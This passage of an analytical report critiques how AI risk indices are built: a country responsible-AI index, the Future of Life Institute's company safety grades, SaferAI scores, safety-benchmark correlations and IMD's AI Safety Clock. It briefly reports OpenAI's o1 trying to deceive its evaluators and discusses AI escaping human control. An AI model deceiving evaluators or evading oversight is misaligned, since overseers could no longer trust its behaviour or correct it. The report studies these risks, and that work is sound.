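Governments tend to publicise their AI strategies but keep quiet about surveillance, so the team had to rely on publicly documented cases and credible reports, and a review team checked each one. More than half of the cases involve mass biometric surveillance.

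The results suggest that the number of unacceptable uses found depends heavily on who is able to look for them. Eight of the 15 highest-ranked countries have a penalty, but Myanmar is the only one of the 15 lowest-ranked countries that does. Before the penalty, the 35 penalised countries score 47 on average and the other 100 score 32. The team penalised both countries in Northern America, 10 of the 32 in Europe and 3 of the 39 in Africa.

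There are at least three explanations, and they probably all apply. Richer governments use more AI of every kind, including unacceptable ones. They also tend to have journalists, courts and campaigners who can expose those uses. The Netherlands, for instance, has an open-government law and a public register of government algorithms. Finally, good policies may do little to stop a police force or an intelligence service from buying what it wants.

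The team acknowledges that unacceptable uses may be easier to detect in open countries, but points out that the 35 penalised countries are a diverse group. They include Belarus, China, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, so researchers can find cases in closed countries, though they may find a smaller share of them. Afghanistan and Turkmenistan may have no penalty because their governments use little AI or because nobody could safely document its use.

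The incident counts in the AGILE Index have the same problem, because better reporting lowers a country's score. The penalty for openness is larger in the Global Index, where a single confirmed case lowers a country's raw score by 4%. A partial remedy would be to give countries without independent media or access to information an "unknown" instead of a multiplier of 1.00, and to publish their scores as ranges. A raw score of 30 would become a range of 27 to 30.

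### Forty-seven versions of the index

An outside check came before publication. Using an adapted version of the European Commission's index-auditing spreadsheet, the auditors recomputed the ranking with different choices. They varied three things in combination:

- **Normalisation**, with seven methods. Five are linear, meaning that equal differences in the raw data stay equal: the index's own method, min-max, dividing by the highest value, theoretical minimum and maximum values, and z-scores. The other two are non-linear, namely percentile ranks and a scale that sets the median country to 50.
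- **Weights**, with three sets: the index's own 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, equal weights, and random weights within a set range.
- **The rule for combining the pillars**, either an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

That makes 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 versions. Five more use only countries' ranks. One takes the median of a country's ranks on all the indicators, and another takes the average. Two use the Borda method, which gives a country one point for each country it beats on an indicator, with equal weights in one version and the index's weights in the other. The last uses the Copeland rule, which compares countries in pairs and gives each country the weights of the pillars on which it is ahead. China beats South Africa on policy and loses on the other two pillars, so with the index's weights China wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

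Under the linear models alone, 32.6% of countries shift by no more than 5 places in any version, and 65.2% by no more than 10. Countries in the middle of the table move more than those at the top and bottom, as in most composite indices.

The auditors also used sensitivity analysis to find which choices cause the changes in the ranking. Changing the normalisation while keeping an arithmetic mean makes little difference. Random weights have a larger effect. Equal weights have a larger effect still, because they raise civil society's share of the score from a tenth to a third. Methods that use only ranks depart further from the published order, and the Copeland rule and geometric averaging depart the most.

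The choice of any single indicator affects the ranking much less than the choice of formula. Leaving out the most influential indicator, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, shifts countries by 34 places in total, or an average of a quarter of a place per country.

Geometric averaging changes the ranks most, even though the auditors softened it. Many countries score zero on some pillar, which would make their geometric mean zero, so the auditors added 50 to every pillar score, took the geometric mean, and subtracted 50. Kosovo, with 0 on policy, 3 on civil society and 61 on enabling conditions, has a raw score of 18.6 with arithmetic averaging and 13.9 with the softened geometric version. Without the added 50, its geometric score would be 0. The choice of constant can also change the order of countries, and the audit tried only one value.

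### The intervals the team published

Adeleke and colleagues publish a rank interval for every country. These are four of them, with the pillar scores.

| Country | Rank | Interval | Policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | [1, 1] | 71 | 43 | 94 |
| United States | 27 | [21, 33] | 51 | 48 | 73 |
| China | 42 | [40, 72] | 51 | 33 | 49 |
| South Africa | 77 | [48, 79] | 11 | 44 | 63 |

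China's published rank (42nd) is near the best end of its interval, and South Africa's (77th) is near the worst end of its own. The weights explain much of this. Policy makes up 60% of the score, and it is China's best pillar and by far South Africa's worst. With the published weights, China leads by 43.6 to 29.7. If policy, civil society and the rule of law had equal weights, and China's penalty stayed in place, the two countries would be nearly tied at 39.8 and 39.1.

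To set the weights for the first edition, members of the core team each divided 100 points among the pillars. The current weights keep roughly the same balance. Adeleke and colleagues gave civil society a low weight partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because its data vary in quality between countries. They hope to raise the weight as the data improve. As in Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, a factor that may be important gets a lower weight because its data are poor.

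The intervals come from 15 of the 47 versions, those that combine a linear normalisation with an arithmetic mean. For each country, the auditors dropped the highest and lowest of the 15 ranks, which leaves 13. Adeleke and colleagues explain that intervals from these versions are easier to interpret and consistent with the index's own method. Methods that use only ranks ignore the index's structure or the size of the gaps between countries. Geometric means react strongly to the many zeros. The team regards these zeros as normal in a field where most governments have only recently begun to act.

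The team's case for excluding the rank-only methods is reasonable, but its case for excluding geometric averaging is weaker. Unlike a change of scale, geometric averaging reflects a different view of the subject, that good policies cannot fully make up for a weak rule of law or a silenced civil society. Many people who work on oversight would agree with that view. Geometric averaging also changes the results more than any other choice, and the team excluded it partly for that reason.

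Some of that sensitivity comes from zeros rather than deeper disagreement, and a good audit would try to separate the two. The auditors could have reported a second interval from the geometric versions, perhaps with several values of the added constant. Readers would then have seen which countries keep their rank whether or not strengths can offset weaknesses.

The intervals also understate the uncertainty because all the versions include the penalty at its published size. Norway's interval is [1, 1] because it ranks first in all 13 versions, but it would rank third without the penalty. If the auditors had drawn the multipliers at random, from no reduction to double the published one, the intervals for Norway, the Netherlands and China would have been wider. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from missing data on misuse, which could move a closed country by several places.

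The intervals also cannot reflect a different idea of what good governance is. Nine days after the Global Index on Responsible AI came out, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai released its own AI governance index. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) puts China second in the world, behind the United States. On the Global Index, China's interval reaches no higher than 40th and the United States' no higher than 21st. The Fudan centre credits China with balanced growth and with sharing the benefits of AI, whereas the Global Index is based on human rights and gives credit for the rule of law, access to information and an active civil society.

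### Oversight on paper and oversight in effect

More oversight should mean less danger if the oversight works. Adeleke and colleagues state that they record the existence and characteristics of governance measures, not whether the measures achieve their aims or how AI affects people's rights. A higher score therefore means that a country has more measures, not necessarily that it is safer.

Under the scoring rules, a country with an unused law can score higher than one with a guideline and three working programmes. Each policy topic is worth 22 points, with up to 16 for frameworks and up to 6 for initiatives. The type of document accounts for up to 12 of the framework points, of which a guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1. A country whose law earns all 16 framework points scores 73%, even if nobody has done anything to carry out the law. A guideline can earn at most 9 points, so a country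 with a guideline and three working programmes, which add 6 points, scores at most 68%.

The team counts initiatives but does not grade them. Each one is worth 2 points up to a maximum of three, whether it is a training workshop or an independent regulator, so a country can collect all 6 points with workshops. That would matter less if workshops were rare, but they are the most common activity. Among the 104 countries with an active framework, the team counted how many had used each kind of measure at least once:

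| Implementation activity | Countries |
|---|---|
| Training courses and workshops | 70 |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 |
| Standards or certification | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluation systems | 22 |
| Advisory groups with several kinds of member | 16 |

The second and fourth rows matter most for oversight of dangerous AI. A workshop may well help officials, but it can't stop anyone from deploying a system.

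Frameworks exist for 42% of all combinations of country and topic, and the team found evidence of implementation for 55% of those. About 23% of all combinations therefore have both a framework and evidence of implementation. The implementation rate is 66% in richer countries and 45% in developing ones. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the rate in Africa is 66% for frameworks on labour and skills and 20% for those on ethics and sustainability.

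One law can also raise many scores at once. The index counts the EU AI Act and other European regulations as binding frameworks for EU members on 10 of its 17 topics. The Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases since the first edition in which a country's rules on a topic became enforceable. Counting the Act is right because it gave EU citizens legal rights. But 21 countries received the credit together, and what each has done with the Act depends on its own regulators.

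On paper, oversight is weakest where governments oversee themselves. Only 18% of countries require public disclosure of government algorithms, the lowest figure of any topic. Even where rules exist, officials may be using AI outside them, for example by using a free chatbot that procurement rules do not cover. A survey of 60 economies, summarised in the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, found that use in government is often informal and that access to AI tools is outpacing official guidance.

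In a foreword to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, warns that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade. By this argument, a weak law can reassure the public and encourage wider use of AI that nobody properly checks. Unlike an enforced law, an unenforced one would then increase risk. The index contains no evidence for or against this. The penalised countries have better policies on average, but that could be entirely because unacceptable uses are more likely to be detected there.

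Even without that evidence, it is fairly clear that oversight should reduce the score in an index of danger only to the extent that someone enforces it. This means multiplying the framework score by a measure of implementation instead of adding the two. In the example above, the country with the unused law would then score 0, which is harsh for a law passed last month but more accurate than 73%.

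The index would miss most catastrophic risk even with a perfect record of enforcement. The topic "Safety and Security" makes up 3% of the raw score, the same weight as the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. Laws that exempt defence and national security keep 90% of their framework points, though military systems are among those most likely to cause irreversible harm. The index does not measure capability, so a country with no AI industry needs the same rules as a country with several frontier developers to earn the same score.

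Measuring effect directly would require different data, such as the number of AI systems that regulators suspended or forced companies to change, or the number of people who got a decision reversed. But a regulator that finds nothing wrong because companies behave well would get the same count as one that never looks.

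## The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute: companies graded by an average

Companies decide how to test, release and monitor their AI systems. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice in six domains. None of the domains measures how capable a company's systems are.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Mistral |
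|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C | C− | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D− |
| **Overall score** | | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.33** |

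Safety frameworks are companies' published plans for managing severe risks. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The other four companies are Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47).

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who leads the AGILE Index team, then graded the companies. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in each domain they were assigned and decided how much each indicator should count. The letters are converted to numbers on the American school scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with 0.3 more or less for a plus or minus. A domain score is the average of the experts'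 grades in that domain, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

The institute seems to round scores down to a letter grade, since xAI gets an F for 0.65, just below the 0.7 for a D−. The scorecard likewise gives OpenAI a C for 2.28, just below the 2.3 for a C+, but one passage of the report calls the grade a C+.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate rank intervals, and some of the gaps between companies' scores are tiny. If four reviewers graded a domain and one raised Alibaba Cloud from a D to a D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 / 4 / 6 = 0.0125, enough to cancel Z.ai's published lead over it.

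### Four editions since 2024

The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Five of the six still have the existential safety grades that the Global Index for AI Safety used in its country scores, while OpenAI's has risen from a D− to a D+. No company scored above a D for existential safety in either of the 2025 editions, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*.

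Overall grades have changed more. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh and from a D to an F. OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also declined. Some of these changes may come from the index itself, since the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the current harms domain, and a new reviewer joined the panel. This was also the first edition for which xAI did not return the survey.

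The reviewers attach more importance to broken promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

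### A D+ that hardly affects the total

Existential safety, the domain closest to catastrophic risk, counts for one sixth of the overall score. If the reviewers had given Anthropic an F (zero) there, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.4, and it would still have ranked first with a C+. Good grades for publishing documents and protecting whistleblowers can therefore make up for having no adequate plan to control very advanced AI.

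Strengths also offset weaknesses within the domain. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy, and graded them above the other companies only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The next table recomputes the overall scores from the published letters with three aggregation rules.

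| Company | Published | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic means are a little below the published scores because letter grades drop the decimals. The top three still keep their order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI tie when ranked by their lowest domain. Meta's position changes most, from a clear fourth under the arithmetic mean to level with Mistral under the other two rules, because of its F on existential safety.

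That tie is partly an artefact, because an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7. If every F is scored as 0.35, Meta's geometric mean is 0.99 and Mistral's is 0.39. All nine companies then rank in the same order as they do under the arithmetic mean.

In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's, so no set of positive weights could reverse that order. The aggregation rule matters more for the leaders' overall grades than for their order. If each company were graded by its lowest domain instead of its average, the best company would get a D+.

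### The same grade at the frontier and behind it

The reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company with modest systems has to meet the same expectations as one with the most powerful systems. That is fair for judging safety practices, but it makes the grades a poor guide to how much danger each company poses.

Suppose danger is capability multiplied by the weakness of safety practice, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If weakness is 1 − score/4.3, where 4.3 is the value of an A+, Anthropic's weakness is 0.38 and Mistral's is 0.92. Mistral would then be more dangerous than Anthropic only if its systems had more than about 41% of the capability of Anthropic's. Nobody has a capability scale on which 41% means anything definite, but the example shows that the company with the worst grade need not be the most dangerous.

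The index's introduction describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them, for as little as $50 per run. Anthropic therefore has the best grade in the index and also built the system the report uses to show how dangerous AI has become. Its overall grade is a C+, the same as in winter 2025, although its systems have become much more capable since then. If the index multiplied capability by weakness in safety, Anthropic's danger score would have risen.

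Companies behind the frontier are also a concern. A company a year behind may reach today's frontier next year with its weak practices unchanged. If it publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot take them back after a problem appears. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models did worst in a new comparison of how AI systems behave when they act on their own. An F for a lagging company is therefore better read as a warning about later danger than as a measure of current danger.

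Grading companies separately also misses how each company affects the risk that others pose. Some of the weakened pledges now depend on what competitors do, so one company's poor practice can relax the obligations of another with a much better grade.

Capability helps decide which companies the institute grades. The institute chose them partly by their place on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two AI answers, though it kept DeepSeek for one more edition when it had no model in the top ten. Once a company is in the index, its place on the leaderboard doesn't affect its grade.

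### Why the institute grades practice, and what companies dispute

The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that public grades can counter this by putting companies' reputations at stake. This probably explains why its index leaves out capability. A company can improve its whistleblowing policy within months, but it is unlikely to build weaker models to get a better grade. The institute let the expert reviewers set the weights so that they could stress what they consider most critical, and it admits that this makes the grades less consistent.

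The institute also admits that companies control most of the evidence. Grades based on public documents can't easily distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that publishes little about it. The institute cannot check companies' official statements, so it assumes they are true.

Companies contest some of the facts behind the grades. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have ties to the Chinese military. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that its use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

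Chinese companies could also argue that voluntary commitments are an American habit, because binding rules and official standards serve much of the same purpose in China. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for this reason, but they still judged Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud passive for relying on government guidance.

### SaferAI's fixed weights

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, fixes its weights in advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The team set the weights within each dimension according to its view of what matters. In the version that the Future of Life Institute (2025) used for an earlier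 edition of its index, covering the known risks well was worth 5% of the total, and a sound internal method for finding unknown risks about 2.5%.

For a few criteria, SaferAI takes the highest of several scores instead of an average. A company can earn full marks for robust evaluation by doing it internally or by hiring outsiders. Letting a high score on one fully make up for a low score on the other makes sense here, because either route achieves the same thing.

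The best overall score was 34%, and the median was 18%. The table gives the results for five companies, with the geometric mean and the lowest dimension recomputed from the four published dimension scores.

| Company | Published score | Geometric mean | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 32% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 19% | 11% |
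| xAI | 16% | 14% | 5% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic under both alternative rules. Anthropic leads on average because of its high scores for treating risks (41%) and governance (49%), while OpenAI's scores are more even. Which of the two leads therefore depends on how far good governance should make up for weak risk analysis.

Meta also ranks above Google DeepMind, the reverse of their order in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks, where Google DeepMind often leaves itself discretion. Other ratings also credit research and documents about individual models. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, but its reviewers do their own scoring and put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta there too.

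Stelling and colleagues assessed what the documents promise, not whether the promises are good enough or whether companies keep them. Their scores predate Anthropic's revised framework of February 2026, which weakened the company's pledge to pause. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

### When a safety score measures capability

Capability may still affect the institute's grades indirectly. Four of the nine indicators in current harms are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model behaves. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether such scores measure anything other than general ability.

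The study used principal component analysis to reduce the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, to one capability score per model. It then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the results on each safety benchmark, which were arranged so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
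|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose strongly with capability. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.68 on average, and ETHICS tracks general ability at least as closely as they do. A developer could train a larger model, get a better score and present that score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

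The negative correlations are just as important for an index. As models improve, they do better on ETHICS and worse on WMDP by about the same amount. An average of the two would hardly change even as the models became much more useful to someone building a weapon.

Those models are now old, and later studies have mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's place on a popular leaderboard and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use a computer over many steps, found that safety generally rises with capability, especially among proprietary models.

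The metric explains some of the disagreement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a standard test of knowledge, but the share of safe records correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. Another flaw in the benchmark's headline metric is that a model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

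Correlations from small samples can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so a correlation between their grades and their capability could be similarly unreliable.

Weak models can also look safe because they fail at the task. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separated safety from inability in eight models that operate a phone. At risky moments, general skill correlated strongly with whether a model took any relevant action (0.91), but only weakly with whether that action was safe (0.24). Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 performed almost equally on ordinary tasks, at 53.0% and 52.8%, but when they acted at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%.

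Averages across safety benchmarks can hide poor results, just as averages across domains can. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for severe risks and found that some with the best average scores had serious weaknesses on individual tests. No model came first on more than two tests.

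## The IMD AI Safety Clock: combining factors by judgement

The AI Safety Index leaves out how powerful a company's systems are. The AI Safety Clock, which the Swiss business school IMD launched in September 2024, treats AI's growing power as the main source of danger. It is a danger index with one reading for the whole world, and midnight stands for disaster. IMD sets the time by judgement, moving the hand towards midnight as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, though effective oversight can move it back.

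### What moves the hand

The page for IMD's *AI Safety Clock* defines the danger as uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that act without human oversight and could do significant harm. Three factors raise this danger. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it works without human input, and execution is how far it can act in the world, for example through power grids, robots, social networks and weapons.

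Sophistication is a form of capability, but autonomy and execution also depend on adoption, because AI can run a power grid only if someone installs it there. IMD (2025) saw evidence of growing autonomy in the bank Wells Fargo's decision to give the whole company AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Oxford Insights gives governments credit for similar rollouts.

Oversight includes national laws, international guidelines and companies' own safety policies. IMD tracks voluntary guidelines because they often become law later, but assesses them differently from binding rules. It considers regulation only as effective as its implementation, and doubts that requiring a human "in the loop" always prevents disaster. In principle, this is a better way to assess oversight than the Global Index on Responsible AI's, which gives points for every law.

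IMD gathers evidence with a private dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Its staff add their own research and the assessments of independent experts.

### Five readings, four advances

IMD (2024) explained with the first update that the scale runs from 11 p.m. to midnight, so the clock started slightly past the halfway point. The pace in the third column is the minutes moved divided by the months since the previous reading.

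| Date | Minutes to midnight | Minutes moved per month | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | | Rapid progress in language models, early AI agents, little reach into the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1.0 | Better agents, open models, deals between AI companies and the military |
| February 2025 | 24 | 0.9 | Cheap open models, more agents, heavy investment, US deregulation, companies putting sales before safety |
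| September 2025 | 20 | 0.6 | GPT-5, agents across whole companies, AI weapons, AI in critical infrastructure |
| March 2026 | 18 | 0.3 | Four flagship models in 25 days, agents in everyday software, robots, military use |

The December 2024 update also covered tests in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to deceive its evaluators, and the California governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of advanced models. IMD treated the spread of open models as adding to the danger, whereas the AGILE Index gives countries points for releasing them.

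The clock's latest advance came with the most mixed news about oversight. IMD (2026) reported that the European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. In the United States, a presidential order directed the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws. Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a more flexible one whose commitments are not binding.

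The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026, and IMD does not appear to have moved it since.

The clock has slowed to about a third of its early pace, even though IMD called the recent run of model releases "relentless". European enforcement may have offset part of the advance. The experts may also hesitate to move the hand much closer to midnight, because it can't go past it. Either explanation fits the published readings.

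Every change to IMD's clock so far has moved it closer to midnight. Its model, the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept since 1947, has moved forward 18 times and back eight, according to ITWeb. In 2010, the *Bulletin* moved it from five minutes to midnight to six because countries were cooperating more on nuclear security and the climate, according to Medill's *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*. IMD's four advances in 18 months don't prove that its clock is biased, since AI did become much more capable in that time. But IMD hasn't yet shown how much oversight it would take to move the clock back.

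IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) does describe such a case. It states that the clock moves away from midnight whenever governments adopt meaningful guardrails, that the EU's AI Act had helped push it back, and that the California veto had moved it closer. Neither movement appears in the readings. The Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before the clock launched, so it can only have affected the starting point. After the veto, the clock stayed at 29 minutes until December.

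### A product, a minimum or an average

IMD argues that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous system poses "a limited risk" if it cannot carry out its plans in the world. That fits multiplying the factors, so that a low one shrinks the result, or using the lowest factor as the score. If the factors were added, high scores on the other two would still produce a high reading. IMD also wrote that the danger grows "exponentially" once an AI system escapes human control, which again suggests multiplication.

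IMD's description of its method gives no formula or weights, so outsiders don't know whether the readings follow this reasoning. The choice of method would greatly affect the readings. In an invented example, each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the minutes left equal 60 × (1 − danger score). Sophistication starts at 0.7, autonomy at 0.5 and execution at 0.3. Better models then raise sophistication to 0.9 and change nothing else.

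| Rule | Minutes to midnight before | Minutes to midnight after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| Product | 53.7 | 51.9 | 1.8 |
| Minimum | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |

The same news can move the clock by four minutes, two minutes or not at all. Four minutes equals the largest change IMD has ever made.

The launch reading is hard to reconcile with a product or a minimum. At 29 minutes to midnight, the danger score is 31/60, or 0.52. The minimum rule would require all three factors to be at least that high, and the product rule would require each to be about 0.80 if they were equal. Yet IMD described AI at the launch as showing "early signs of agents" and "limited physical-world impact". Michael Wade, the IMD professor who created the clock, wrote in *I Launched the AI Safety Clock* that AI remained largely under human control. An average gives the same reading with sophistication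 at 0.80, autonomy at 0.45 and execution at 0.30, which seem much closer to those descriptions.

The minutes may not be proportional to risk, in which case this calculation fails. The experts may also have picked a starting time near the middle so that the clock could move either way. But if the readings behave like an average, AI that was perfectly sophisticated and autonomous but couldn't act on the world would put the clock at 20 minutes to midnight, although by IMD's reasoning such AI poses only a limited risk.

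IMD seemed to return to that reasoning in March 2026. It expected the next move to depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crosses certain thresholds, such as agents running continuously across organisations with little human oversight, or models planning strategically over longer periods or coordinating with other AI systems. Under a threshold rule, unlike the three rules in the table, the hand would stand still until AI crossed a threshold and then jump.

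The role of oversight is also unclear. Wade says that effective regulation could "slow down or even reverse the clock's progress" (IMD). If good regulation removes a fixed share of the danger, it moves the hand back further the later it arrives. Removing a fifth would move the hand back about 6 minutes from a reading of 29 minutes to midnight, and about 8 from a reading of 18. If regulation instead removes a fixed number of minutes, its timing makes no difference. IMD's table tracing each reading through the three factors has no column for oversight, and it lists US deregulation and the companies' retreat from safety under execution.

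### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot run uncertainty or sensitivity analyses on the clock, because there are no indicators to drop, weights to vary or formulas to swap. By contrast, Stanford's Vibrancy Tool lets anyone change the weights, and Campello and colleagues could recompute the Global AI Index thousands of times because Tortoise publishes its data.

Readers also cannot tell how much regulation would offset a gain in capability. The two-minute advance of March 2026 could be three minutes forward for technology and one back for European enforcement, or equally ten forward and eight back. Enforcing the world's first comprehensive AI law hardly matters in the first case, but in the second it offset most of the risk added by six months of progress. A government would need to know which is true to judge its policies by the clock.

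Some developments could count in either direction. IMD reported that the United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's best chips to China while approving exports of up to 35,000 chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Export controls might lower the danger by slowing Chinese developers, or raise it by making AI more of a race. IMD presented the dispute as an intensifying rivalry, which suggests that IMD counted it as a danger, but readers can't be sure.

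The clock's scope is also loosely defined. The same update covered job cuts at the payments company Block and at Amazon, and a United Nations finding that AI threatens women's jobs more than men's. These are real concerns, but they are only remotely connected to AI escaping human control. A published list of indicators would show whether they affected the clock's setting.

An unchanged reading is no easier to interpret. IMD may have judged the incidents outside test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 too small to matter, or it may not have reassessed the clock yet.

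Finally, a single time doesn't show how much the experts disagree. A panel of five with readings of 17, 18, 18, 18 and 19 minutes has the same average, 18, as a panel with readings of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26. In either panel, one member changing their reading by ten minutes would move the average by two, as much as the clock advanced in March 2026. Such a change would be extraordinary in the first panel but well within the existing spread of opinion in the second.

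### The case for judgement

IMD defends its approach with research on combining assessments. Combined assessments from people with different expertise who work independently tend to be more accurate than individual ones. When nobody knows which method is best, using several is also safer than relying on one. IMD adds that experts and data have different weaknesses, so each can make up for some of the other's.

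The gain in accuracy depends on the word "independently". If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts has an error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If ten experts are each typically off by 10 minutes, their average is typically off by 3.2 minutes if their errors are uncorrelated, and by 7.4 minutes if the correlation is 0.5. Adding more experts barely helps in the second case. People who follow the same AI news probably share many errors, and a dashboard built on news feeds may make this worse, because press attention to AI can grow faster than the danger. IMD concedes that "few, if any, true experts exist" on this risk.

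If the same people always set the clock five minutes too late, the error cancels when they compare March with September. The direction of the clock's movement is therefore probably more reliable than the time it shows, and IMD calls the clock a signal of trends.

Experts using judgement can also take account of events that nobody foresaw, which a fixed formula cannot do. In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its safeguards for military use or lose its contract, and the company refused (IMD). Someone choosing indicators for an index in 2024 would probably not have included one for that. Experts can also let the effect of one factor depend on another, unlike an index that always counts each indicator as either raising or lowering risk.

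IMD's other argument is about communication. IMD wants to reach the public as well as specialists, and it chose a clock because the Doomsday Clock had succeeded in raising awareness of nuclear risk. Readers can understand a time on a clock without knowing what a z-score is. At the launch, IMD (2024) said the purpose was to "raise awareness, not alarm".

Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* mocked the "dusty Cold War metaphor" and pointed out that the school had Saudi funding. The complaint about inscrutability is more serious, because a sponsor's influence would matter less if anyone could check the clock's reading.

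Wade has also presented the clock to the public with more certainty than its method supports. He told readers of *TIME* that it rested on "hard data" and that, if uncontrolled AI is coming, the world was about halfway there. On its own page, IMD says that its numbers are not definitive predictions, and compares forecasting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. Some readers will surely take 18 minutes to midnight to mean a 70% chance of disaster. The prominent figures in AI whom IMD quotes give far lower estimates, between 10% and 30%, for outcomes such as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

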